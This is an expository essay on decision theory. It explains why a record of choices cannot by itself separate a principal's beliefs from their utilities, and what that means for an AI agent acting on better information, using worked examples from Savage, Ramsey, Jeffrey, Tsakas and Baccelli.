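# Separating what a principal believes from what a principal wants when specifying an AI agent's goals

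## Beliefs, utilities and why an agent needs both

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know how things will turn out. On its standard account, a choice depends on what the person believes about the world and what the person wants from it. The two are hard to tell apart from the choice alone. Someone who keeps all her savings in cash may expect share prices to crash, or she may think a crash is unlikely but dread it so much that she avoids shares anyway.

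Economists and philosophers have worked on this difficulty for about a century, mostly to measure or predict people. It becomes more practical when an AI system chooses on someone's behalf. The AI system is the *agent*, and the person or organisation it acts for is the *principal*. An agent often has information that its principal lacks, which is a large part of the reason for having one. It then has to work out what the principal's past choices imply for a situation that the principal would see differently.

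### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). A *state* is one way the world might turn out, described fully enough to settle everything that matters to the choice. An *act* is an option, which Savage treats as a list of what the person gets in each state. The scheme handles uncertainty about what an option does by adding states. A walker who is unsure whether her umbrella leaks has four states to consider: rain or no rain, each with or without a leak.

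The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a walk in doubtful weather to show how acts, states and outcomes fit together. Suppose the walker's umbrella is sound, and attach some numbers to her outcomes:

| Act | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable walk (10) | miserable wet walk (0) |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable walk (8) | comfortable walk (8) |

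The numbers are *utilities*, which record how much she wants each outcome. Her *belief* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the states. The *expected utility* of an act $f$ is the average of its utilities, weighted by her beliefs:

$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s))$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability she gives to state $s$, and $u(f(s))$ is the utility of the act's outcome in that state. If she puts the chance of rain at 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, so she takes it. She would leave it behind only if she thought the chance of rain was below 20%.

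The utility numbers get their meaning from lotteries with known odds. An 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 means she finds the comfortable walk exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of the very comfortable walk and a 20% chance of the wet one. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

The shape of a person's utility function represents her attitude to risk. She is *risk-averse* if she prefers a sure sum to a gamble that pays the same on average, and *risk-neutral* if she does not mind which she gets. Suppose the utility of $x$ dollars is $\sqrt{x}$. An even chance of \$100 or nothing pays \$50 on average, but its expected utility is ½ × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of \$25 for certain. So this person would swap the gamble for any sure sum above \$25.

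### Reading beliefs from bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey thought the difference between firm and weak belief lay in how far we would act on it, which suggests that we could find out another person's probabilities from how they would act. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he rejected the idea that a strong belief is one that comes with a strong feeling, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted".

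Betting is a convenient action for inferring beliefs. As Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, a person who bets is trying only to profit from the way she thinks the world goes, not to change it. If she prefers more money to less and bets on one event over another, that suggests she thinks that event is more likely. Baccelli calls any attempt to infer beliefs from preferences in this way the betting approach.

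The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, inferred the probability a person gives an event from the terms on which she would bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays \$100 if it rains. A risk-neutral person who will pay up to \$30 for it gives rain a 30% chance. But this inference fails if she is risk-averse. Someone with the square-root utility above who gives rain a 50% chance values the same ticket at \$25, so an observer who assumed she was risk-neutral would conclude that she gives rain a 25% chance.

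Savage avoided this problem by holding the prize fixed and letting the person choose the event. In his example, someone is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. We let him pick an egg and give him a dollar if it proves good. Both bets pay a dollar or nothing, so he does best to pick the egg he thinks is more likely to be good, however much he values a dollar. We can turn this ranking into a probability by also offering bets with known odds. Suppose he is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the brown egg is good and one that pays a dollar if a ticket drawn at random from 100 is one of 90 winners. He then gives the brown egg a 90% chance of being good.

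Savage's offer also promises that we will in any event exchange the two eggs for two of guaranteed goodness. Without that clause, the man has a *stake* in the eggs, so the value of the dollar to him might depend on whether his breakfast is ruined. Baccelli gives a case where a stake makes it impossible to infer beliefs from bets. You ask a local expert who will win an election in her country. She expects a certain candidate to win, but she considers his victory such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that he will lose.

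Ramsey's method is the earliest of the three and in one respect the most ambitious, because it derives both a scale of wants and a scale of beliefs from the same set of preferences. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs it in four steps.

1. Find a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person, such as that there is a dust storm on Mars. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral.
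2. Check that she thinks it as likely as not. Suppose she prefers sun to snow, yet is indifferent between "sun if there is a storm, snow if not" and "snow if there is a storm, sun if not". Then she must give the storm a probability of one half.
3. Use this even chance as a measuring rod. An outcome that she finds exactly as good as an even chance of two others lies halfway between them in utility, and repeated halving fills in the scale.
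4. Use the scale to measure her belief in any other proposition $P$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two outcomes she values differently, and let $Z$ be something she finds exactly as good as "$X$ if $P$, $Y$ if not". Her degree of belief in $P$ is then

$$\text{bel}(P) = \frac{u(Z) - u(Y)}{u(X) - u(Y)}$$

If $X$ scores 1, $Y$ scores 0 and $Z$ scores 0.3, she gives $P$ a 30% chance. Bradley calls this task the simultaneous determination of belief and desire, and he thinks Ramsey's solution is in many ways still unsurpassed. The solution assumes that she chooses by expected utility. The last step also assumes that $X$ and $Y$ are each worth the same to her whether or not $P$ is true, which Savage's exchange of eggs was meant to ensure.

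### What a representation theorem establishes

These procedures work only if a person's choices are consistent enough for the numbers to exist. A *representation theorem* makes this requirement precise by listing conditions on choices, called axioms, and showing that anyone who meets them can be described as maximising expected utility.

One such axiom, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence is that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up poorer, with the same thing she started with. Another axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle, requires that the choice between two acts not depend on states in which both give the same outcome.

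John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind in 1944 for lotteries with given odds. Savage's theorem covers the harder and more common case where nobody supplies the odds. Savage used only a person's preferences among acts to derive a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Within the theorem, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If that uniqueness could be taken at face value, an agent with enough data on its principal's choices could compute what the principal believes.

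There are two reasons for caution. First, the uniqueness depends on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that even choices that satisfy all of Savage's axioms cannot confirm this assumption. Second, the probabilities and utilities that describe a person's choices need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges this, but adds that inference to the best explanation favours treating them as such. Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism*, arguing that the theorems can neither tell us what degrees of belief are nor justify maximising expected utility. This dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants a compact summary of past choices, but it matters a good deal for an agent that will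 combine the derived utilities with different probabilities.

### Copying a choice and improving on it

Many agents don't need to separate what a principal believes from what the principal wants. If an agent's job is to repeat or predict the principal's choices among the same options, on the same information, it only needs a good enough record of those choices. Any two explanations that fit the record equally well also agree about the next choice of the same kind. For example, an agent that packs an umbrella on the mornings when a walker would have packed it does exactly as well as she does, even if it has no idea why she wants it.

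It also does no better than she does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an extreme case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. We could imitate the person perfectly, but we would still have to find out what they want. He writes that a perfectly accurate model takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the person's decisions, an agent needs to know which parts of their behaviour express what they want and which come from error, and more accurate prediction does not help with that.

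The walker's choice to take her umbrella has at least two possible explanations. The one given above is that she scores being wet at 0 and puts the chance of rain at 30%. But she might instead loathe being wet, scoring it at −30, and put the chance of rain at only 10%. Going without the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, which is still less than the 8 she gets from taking it. Now suppose her agent receives a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 15%. Under the first explanation, going without is now worth 8.5, so she should leave the umbrella at home. Under the second, going without is worth 4, so she should take it. The agent therefore can't work out what she should do from her earlier choice and the forecast alone.

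In this small case, we could learn how much she minds the rain by also asking her about a draw with known odds between a wet walk and a very comfortable one. But the state-by-state freedom that Baccelli identifies suggests that such tests cannot always separate beliefs from utilities.

New options cause the same trouble as new information. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) analyzes the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses, and refusal leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski combines two utility functions, one selfish and one that gives equal weight to both players' payoffs, with three sets of expectations about what responders will refuse. Four of the resulting six types of proposer offer half. If a proposer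 thinks the chance of acceptance climbs from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to half, he offers half whether he is selfish or fair-minded. An agent could play this game for him without knowing which he is. If the responder could no longer refuse, the agent would need to know, because a selfish proposer would want to offer nothing and a fair-minded one would still want to offer half.

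People's mistakes can also hide what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict his behaviour very well and still miss what he values. They also describe someone who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding the donut shop on the direct route because she knows she would give in. Or she may have set out for a noodle shop, found it closed and gone to the cafe instead. Next time, an agent that knows about the closure should keep her on the long route in the first case and send her straight to the cafe in the second.

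Some people would question whether the agent should substitute its own beliefs at all. Abram Demski argues in *Policy Alignment* that maximising a person's utility according to the AI's beliefs is not the same as doing what the person would want, even if the AI knows the utility function exactly. A pessimistic walker who distrusts forecasts would want the umbrella packed even if the agent expected no rain. But people mostly care about how things are, not just how they seem. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, gives the example of wanting other people to actually be happy, including people one will never meet. An agent that acted only on its principal's beliefs would serve that wish badly whenever those beliefs were wrong. The essay also raises a problem for relying on the agent's beliefs, which is that if someone values the happiness of ghosts, an agent with no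 ghosts in its picture of the world cannot represent what that person wants.

An agent may have a record of its principal's choices that fits several combinations of beliefs and utilities, and may also know something the principal does not. The central question is how it should act then. If the same act is best under every combination, the agent doesn't need to determine which one is correct. If the best act depends on which combination is correct, the agent needs something besides the record, either a separate measurement of what the principal believes or an assumption about what the principal believes or wants. The remaining questions are which measurements the agent can trust, which assumptions it is entitled to make, and how it should act if these still don't settle which act is best.

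## What a full record of choices leaves undetermined

A longer record of the walker's choices would rule out many explanations of a single choice about an umbrella. An observer could offer her bets on the weather and vary the prizes until he knew how she would choose between any two acts. But infinitely many belief–utility pairs would still fit her choices, including at least one for every probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1. Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that even a complete experiment, which in effect covers every possible menu of acts, would not show which belief the person actually holds.

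### How belief and utility trade off

Expected utility depends on beliefs and wants only through the product of probability and utility in each state. If we double a state's probability and halve the utilities in it, the product stays the same, so even a full record of choices can't determine the probability and the utilities separately.

Suppose a person's choices fit a belief $m$ and utilities $u_s(x)$, where the subscript allows the same payoff $x$ to be worth different amounts in different states. Pick any other belief $n$ that has *full support*, meaning that it gives every state a positive probability. Now rescale the utilities state by state:

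$$v_s(x) = \frac{m(s)}{n(s)}\, u_s(x)$$

The expected utility of any act $f$ under the new pair is then

$$\sum_s n(s)\, v_s(f(s)) = \sum_s n(s)\, \frac{m(s)}{n(s)}\, u_s(f(s)) = \sum_s m(s)\, u_s(f(s))$$

The $n(s)$ cancels in each state, so every act's expected utility is unchanged. Both pairs therefore give the same ranking of acts, and no choice among acts is evidence for one pair over the other.

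With $K$ states, the new belief consists of $K$ probabilities that must add up to 1, so we can choose $K-1$ of them freely, and that choice fixes all the ratios $m(s)/n(s)$. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that even if people who satisfy Savage's axioms all bet differently, we could describe every one of them as thinking all the states equally likely. Their disagreements would then appear as differences in how much they value payoffs in each state.

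Only one of these beliefs is compatible with utilities that are the same in every state, so Savage's theorem needs that assumption to identify a single belief. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) avoids this problem by using more than choices among acts. The decision-maker ranks probability distributions over potential outcomes, which describe what would happen under each option.

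### A wife and an insurance policy

Tsakas illustrates the problem with a man who is completely paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within the year. An insurer offers his wife a policy that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. She is risk-neutral and indifferent between buying the policy and not buying it. Buying it leaves her \$10,000 poorer if he recovers and \$90,000 richer if he doesn't.

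Here are two of the pairs that fit:

| | Chance of recovery | Value of \$1,000 if he recovers | Value of \$1,000 if he stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair B | 0.1 | 81 | 1 |

Under pair A, the policy brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 90 = 9 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under pair B, the expected gain is 0.9 × 90 = 81 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 81, so she is indifferent under both pairs. The multiplier of 81 in pair B's loss comes from the rescaling formula. Cutting the probability of recovery from 0.9 to 0.1 multiplies the value of money after recovery by 9, and raising the probability of paralysis from 0.1 to 0.9 divides the value of money in that state by 9, so the ratio of the first value to the second rises by a factor of 81.

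An observer who assumed that the wife had no stake in her husband's health would settle on pair A and conclude that she is confident he will recover. That conclusion is wrong in the earlier version of the example, which *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering, and she would pay so little for the policy because money means far more to her if she can spend it with him.

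The mistake is harmless for an insurer who only needs to know the highest premium she would accept, because all the pairs imply the same premium. Many theorists thought this was all anyone needed, and treated the assumption that utility is the same in every state as a convenient way to write the model down that implied nothing about what the person really believes. But when the economist Robert Aumann described a similar case to Savage in a letter, Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious and said he would put up with it only because he had no better theory.

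Tsakas answers the theorists by adding a third party, the husband's employer, who will extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. The employer regards the wife's opinion as the best available estimate. If he infers her belief from the insurance and assumes she has no stake, he gets 90% and extends the contract, which he would not have done had he known what she actually believed.

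### When the same news calls for opposite actions

An employer wants to know the wife's belief for his own purposes. We can extend Tsakas's example by giving her an agent that buys insurance for her. The agent knows every choice she has ever made. It also obtains a reliable prognosis, which she has not seen, that puts the chance of recovery at 0.5. The agent keeps her utilities but replaces her belief with that probability.

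If we count money in the state where he stays paralysed as 1, buying the policy is now worth:

- under pair A, 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40
- under pair B, 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 81 × 10 = −360

So the agent should buy the insurance if pair A is right and refuse it if pair B is right. Under pair A, she had expected him to recover, so the prognosis is bad news and makes insurance against paralysis more attractive. Under pair B, the prognosis makes the insurance less attractive, because he is much more likely to recover than she had feared, and she would most regret having spent the premium if he recovers.

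The two pairs are the ends of a range. If she gives recovery a probability $p$, her indifference implies that money is worth $9(1-p)/p$ times as much to her if he recovers. When the agent learns that the true chance is $q$, the value of buying the policy works out as

$$90 \times \frac{p-q}{p}$$

The agent should therefore buy when the prognosis is worse than she thought and refuse when it is better. It only needs to know which side of $q$ her belief falls on. If it knew that her belief lay between 0.1 and 0.9, it could refuse the policy at a prognosis of 0.95 and buy it at 0.05. If the prognosis were also between 0.1 and 0.9, the agent couldn't decide, and her past insurance choices wouldn't help. It would need to measure her belief in a way that her stake doesn't distort.

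The sizes of the two results mean less than their signs, because the sizes depend on the choice of unit. If we count money after recovery as 1 instead, the gain under pair A is still 40, but the loss under pair B shrinks from 360 to about 4.4. To average over the pairs, an agent would first have to justify a common unit.

### What the record does settle

For each state, the choices fix the product of probability and utility, apart from the unit and a constant. They also fix the person's tastes within a state, because rescaling multiplies all the utilities there by the same positive number, which changes neither the order of the payoffs nor the person's attitude to risk. Baccelli finds it thought-provoking that choices leave beliefs almost entirely open yet determine nearly everything decision theorists usually want to know about desires. But an agent with new information needs the one thing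 about desires that choices leave open, which is how much a dollar in one state is worth compared with a dollar in another. In the wife's case, that is the difference between 1 and 81.

The constants matter too. Tsakas gives the rescaling in a more general form, in which we may also add a different constant $\alpha_s$ to the utilities in each state and multiply everything by a common positive number $\beta$:

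$$v_s = \alpha_s + \beta\, \frac{m(s)}{n(s)}\, u_s$$

The number $\beta$ only changes the unit. The constants represent how much the person cares about the state itself, regardless of what she is paid in it. The wife presumably wants her husband to get better far more than she wants any sum of money. But his recovery adds the same amount to the expected utility of buying and of not buying, so her insurance choices would be the same if she did not care about it. An agent that only buys insurance can ignore how much she values his recovery, but one that could spend her money on a treatment needs to know, because the treatment changes the chance of recovery. The agent could not learn this value from any record of her bets.

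Suppose a person's choices never depend on what she would receive in some state. She may think the state is impossible, or she may think it quite likely but not care what she is paid in it, like the election expert who expects a disaster. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which states she considers possible. By Baccelli's account, the only firm conclusion they support about her beliefs is that she gives an event some positive probability if what she would get in it ever affects her choices. They cannot show that she thinks one event likelier than another.

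All this assumes that her beliefs do not depend on what she does. Baccelli shows that dropping this assumption allows more alternatives. A manager may think a course of action makes high profits more likely but dislike the effort it takes. If the two effects cancel out exactly, she will choose just as she would if she thought she had no influence on profits and did not mind the effort.

Real records are also short and noisy, which makes beliefs and wants harder to separate even where separating them is possible in principle. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits an expected-utility model to the choices of large language models. If the estimated beliefs change and the estimated utilities change to compensate, the predicted choices stay almost the same. The paper claims that choices under uncertainty carry little information for separating beliefs from utilities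 at realistic sample sizes, though it does not rule out separating them.

### A different freedom in Jeffrey's theory

Savage keeps states, outcomes and acts apart. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that does without the distinction, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In it, a person has preferences among propositions, such as "I get promoted", and every proposition $X$ has both a probability $P(X)$ and a utility $V(X)$. The utility is how well the person expects things to go if $X$ is true. For two propositions that cannot both be true, it is therefore an average:

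$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

Here too, different pairs fit the same preferences, but for another reason. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's theorem on the subject. A second pair $P', V'$ represents the same preferences as $P, V$ exactly when there are numbers $a, b, c, d$ such that

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(cV(X) + d), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{aV(X) + b}{cV(X) + d}$$

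and three conditions hold:

- $ad - bc > 0$, which keeps the order of preference from reversing
- $cV(T) + d = 1$, where $T$ is a proposition that is bound to be true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1
- $cV(X) + d > 0$ for every $X$ that the person considers possible, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

If $c$ is zero, $d$ must be 1. The probabilities then stay the same and only the zero and unit of utility change, as in Savage's theory. The result differs from Savage's only when $c$ is not zero, because the new probability of a proposition then depends on how good the proposition is.

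Take a man who is waiting to hear about his job, and set $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.2$ and $d = 1$. The overall utility of his situation is 0, so the second condition holds. The third also holds, as long as everything he considers possible has a utility above −5.

| Proposition | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.32 | 1.875 |
| No change | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
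| Redundancy | 0.30 | −2 | 0.18 | −3.33 |
| Promotion or no change | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| No change or redundancy | 0.80 | −0.75 | 0.68 | −0.88 |

Both pairs rank the five propositions in the same order. Under the first pair, he thinks redundancy is more likely than promotion. Under the second, he thinks promotion is more likely, but he values it less and dreads redundancy more than under the first.

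An agent that uses its own probabilities can again go wrong. In the example, suppose the agent could arrange a reorganisation that it knows is equally likely to end in promotion or redundancy. This is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 with the first pair's utilities, which is better than no change, but about −0.73 with the second pair's, which is worse.

The transformation is much more limited than Savage-style rescaling, which can turn a full-support belief into any other. Once we have fixed the zero and unit of utility, $c$ is the transformation's only free number, and the relative odds of two propositions change only if one is better than the other. If we could assume that money is worth the same to the wife in every state, her choices would fix her belief in the Savage-style case, but this would not help with Jeffrey's theory, because two propositions with equal utility under one pair also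 have equal utility under the other.

More preferences would help, however. Savage asks people to rank acts that attach any outcome to any state, whereas in Jeffrey's theory each proposition keeps the probability the person already gives it. If the man also told us whether he preferred an even chance of promotion or redundancy to no change, his answer would rule out one of the two pairs in the table. But many of the gambles Savage needs could never take place. Broome's example is a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, which is impossible because no coin can control the weather. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that nobody has to imagine such gambles.

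In one case, the preferences fix the probabilities without any additions. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, any non-zero $c$ makes $cV(X) + d$ negative for some proposition, which the third condition forbids. But Broome finds it hard to say what would make someone's preferences unlimited in this sense. It is not enough that for every prospect there is a better one and a worse one.

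Some of the alternative pairs look odd enough to rule out on grounds other than the choices themselves. Abram Demski describes one in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*. A traveller must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. More is at stake in Left World, so she goes left. Demski then applies a Bolker-style transformation, drawn as a 30-degree rotation on a graph of $P$ against $P \times V$. She still goes left, but the probability that she is in Left World, given that she goes left, falls from a half to about a quarter. The new pair describes someone who treats her own choice of path as evidence about where the city is. An observer who assumes she does not do this can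 discard the pair.

We could also ask the person which of two things is likelier. One reply in a discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that defends Jeffrey's framework, suggests adding such comparative judgements to the preferences. This would work because, by a theorem cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions that rank all the propositions in the infinite range Bolker assumes in the same order of likelihood must be the same function. So any two different sets of beliefs that fit the man's preferences must disagree about which proposition is likelier in at least one pair, as the beliefs in the table do about promotion and redundancy. Enough honest answers to such questions would leave only one set of beliefs that fits.

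## When bets can be read as beliefs

Many combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same bets. Reading a person's beliefs from her bets means choosing the combination in which a dollar is worth the same to her whatever happens. This is often sensible, since someone who bets on a coin toss will value her winnings as much after heads as after tails. It is doubtful when the event matters to her for other reasons, and her bets may not show that it does.

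Baccelli tests this with the example of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He knows the procedure, and she wants his opinion of her chances, perhaps to decide whether to go ahead. A decision theorist tries to find out his opinion for her by letting him bet on the result, for prizes of up to \$100. If the operation succeeds, $x$ dollars are worth $x$ to him. Baccelli stipulates what Mr Smith believes about her chances, then varies what money would be worth to him if she died, to see whether his bets reveal that belief.

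| If she dies, he becomes | Value of $x$ dollars if she dies | Chance of success he believes in | Savage postulate that fails | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | Fourth | A different chance for each size of prize |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 2/3 | Third | Failure is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated | the same for every $x$ | 1/2 | None | Success is certain |
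| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | None | Success has a 2/3 chance |

### Caution and asceticism show up in choices

Without his wife's support, the cautious husband would give up his ambitious projects and take fewer risks with money. He violates Savage's fourth postulate, which requires that if someone would rather bet on one event than another for one prize, he would also rather bet on it for any other prize.

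Suppose one ticket pays if the operation fails, which he thinks has a 50% chance. Another pays if the operation succeeds and he also draws the one red ball from an urn of five, which has a 10% chance. With a \$100 prize, the failure ticket is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the urn ticket is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the urn ticket. With a \$9 prize, the urn ticket is worth only 0.9 and the failure ticket is worth 1.5, so he takes that one instead.

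An observer who used only one size of prize would miss this and get a precise but wrong answer. For \$100, Mr Smith finds a bet on failure as good as a bet on success combined with a one-in-ten draw. The observer would conclude that Mr Smith thinks failure is a tenth as likely as success, and so gives success a 91% chance. The same method gives 75% with a \$9 prize and 50% with a \$1 prize. The last figure is right, but the observer couldn't tell from the bets that \$1 is the correct prize to use.

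Savage's method allows any attitude to risk, as long as it is the same in every state. But a person can become more careful after a bereavement without being irrational. Baccelli describes Savage's fourth postulate as a consistency condition on the method of measurement, which we should not be too quick to impose on the person.

If the operation failed, the ascetic husband would turn to prayer and find money a burden. He still prefers more money to less because he thinks his wife will probably live, so a sure \$1 is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him. But he would refuse a free ticket that paid \$1 only if the operation failed, because it is worth −1/3 to him. This violates Savage's third postulate, which requires that someone who prefers one sure prize to another also prefers it as the prize in any particular event, unless he does not care what he gets in that event. Baccelli compares the postulate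 to requiring that whenever a society prefers one thing to another, all its members do too.

To the ascetic husband, a ticket on something impossible is worth zero, and a ticket on failure is worth less than zero. If we read his bets as beliefs, he considers failure less likely than something impossible, which no set of probabilities allows. An observer who compared the two tickets would see that something had gone wrong, but one who noticed only that Mr Smith never bet on failure might conclude that he was sure his wife would live.

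Varying the size of the prize would not expose the ascetic husband, because given two events, he prefers to bet on the same one whether the prize is \$1 or \$100. Someone can therefore violate the third postulate while satisfying the fourth, which Baccelli says nobody had previously pointed out, so an observer has to test both.

### Devastation and low spirits do not

If the operation failed and Mrs Smith died, nothing her husband could receive would matter to him. In Savage's terms, the failure of the operation is a *null event* for him, meaning his choices never depend on what he would get if it happened. Savage's theorem gives every null event a probability of zero. Mrs Smith would therefore hear that her husband, a surgeon, was certain the operation would succeed, when he thinks it has an even chance of failing.

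As with the election expert, we cannot tell from a person's choices whether he thinks an event won't happen or doesn't care what he receives if it does. Baccelli calls the first kind of event *cognitively null* and the second *conatively null*. We cannot avoid the problem by requiring that no event be null, because people could then give zero probability only to a contradiction. The requirement would also conflict with Savage's postulates, which imply that each single state is null.

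The error is at least confined to the null event. If Mr Smith also bet on whether the operation would succeed within three hours or take longer, the observer could still correctly work out how likely he thought one was relative to the other.

The downhearted husband would carry on with his life if the operation failed, but he would enjoy everything half as much. A \$100 bet on success is worth 50 to him and the same bet on failure is worth 25. A man who put the chance of success at two thirds and would enjoy money equally either way would make the same choices. The two-to-one ratio holds for every prize, and Mr Smith always prefers more money to less, so he passes both of Savage's tests. An observer has less reason to suspect a mistake than with the devastated husband, because two thirds is an ordinary opinion for a surgeon to hold.

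The difference arises because we can multiply all the utilities in a state by a positive number without changing choices, as long as we adjust the probabilities to compensate. Doubling $x/2$ gives $x$, so we can describe the downhearted husband as if money were worth the same to him in both states but his probabilities were different. No positive multiplier turns $\sqrt{x}$ or $-x$ into $x$, so caution and asceticism still show in choices.

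### Passing the tests does not rule out a stake

Savage's third and fourth postulates require a person's *preferences* to be state-independent. She must rank prizes the same way in every event that matters to her choices, and the size of the prize must not affect which event she bets on. Her *utility* is state-independent if a prize is actually worth as much to her in one state as in another, which is a separate condition. The downhearted husband has state-independent preferences but state-dependent utility, and his choices can reveal only his preferences.

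If a principal's choices break one of these postulates, the agent has reason to distrust the usual reading of her bets. If her choices satisfy both, the agent can rule out changes like caution and asceticism, but not a change in how much she would enjoy money.

This can happen without grief or any other strong feeling. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated it in 1990 with exchange rates. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in the other, and a woman is indifferent between a \$1 bet on the 100-yen state and a \$1 bet on the 200-yen state. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states concludes that she gives each state a probability of 1/2.

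Another observer counts in yen. In his terms, she is indifferent between 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in the other. If a yen is worth the same to her in both states, she must think the 100-yen state is twice as likely, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 200$$

If she is also risk-neutral, her bets satisfy Savage's postulates in either currency. The two observers agree about every choice she would make, and the exchange rates are public. They disagree only about which currency has a constant value to her. The dollar reading would fit someone who earns and spends dollars where dollar prices are steady, and the yen reading would fit someone who does the same in yen. Both could be wrong about a person who spends some of each.

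This matters if an agent with better information bets for her. Suppose the agent learns that the 100-yen state has a 60% chance. If dollars have a constant value to her, a \$1 bet on that state is worth 0.6 dollars and a \$1 bet on the other is worth 0.4 dollars, so the agent should bet on the 100-yen state. If yen have a constant value, the same two bets are worth 60 yen and 80 yen, so the agent should bet on the 200-yen state.

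Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions do not avoid the difficulty. Some of his successors rely only on the test of swapping the two prizes. For a risk-neutral bettor, the 100-yen state passes this test with prizes in dollars but fails it with prizes in yen. Ramsey also required that the person not mind whether the event happened, but Baccelli replies that relying on this amounts to assuming the problem is already solved.

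### Can we put the state into the outcome?

The case of Mr Smith comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which Jacques Drèze published as an appendix to one of his essays. Savage conceded the difficulty but also replied that Aumann had described the outcomes in too little detail. Mr Smith would receive either "\$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "\$50 and the operation has failed", rather than just "\$50". These are different outcomes, so he can value them differently, and each can have a single fixed utility.

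This is hard to fault as a description of what Mr Smith cares about, but it causes a problem when we apply Savage's theorem to the new outcomes. The theorem requires preferences among all acts, and an act can assign any outcome to any state. One such act gives "\$50 and the operation has succeeded" in a state where the operation has failed. With two prizes, \$0 and \$50, and two results of the operation, there are four outcomes and therefore sixteen acts, only four of which are possible.

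Savage wrote back that it might seem grotesque to say he would not mind being hanged as long as it did not damage his health or reputation, but that he wanted a language for discussing the danger of hanging.

The method also depends on the impossible acts. Savage needs to offer the same prize on both events, and nobody can do that when the prize is "\$50 and the operation has succeeded", because a failed operation can't deliver it. The redescription changes neither the bets someone could actually offer Mr Smith nor his choices among them. If he is downhearted, those choices still fit both a one-half and a two-thirds chance of success. His opinions about the impossible acts might distinguish between the two, but no one can watch him choose such an act. We could ask him to imagine these outcomes, but his answers would be hypothetical preferences, not bets.

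Later theorems need fewer acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that adding structure to the set of prospects gives a similar result without requiring every act. It also reports that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu get essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts, meaning acts that each give the same outcome in every state. But if every outcome includes the result of the operation, even one constant act is impossible.

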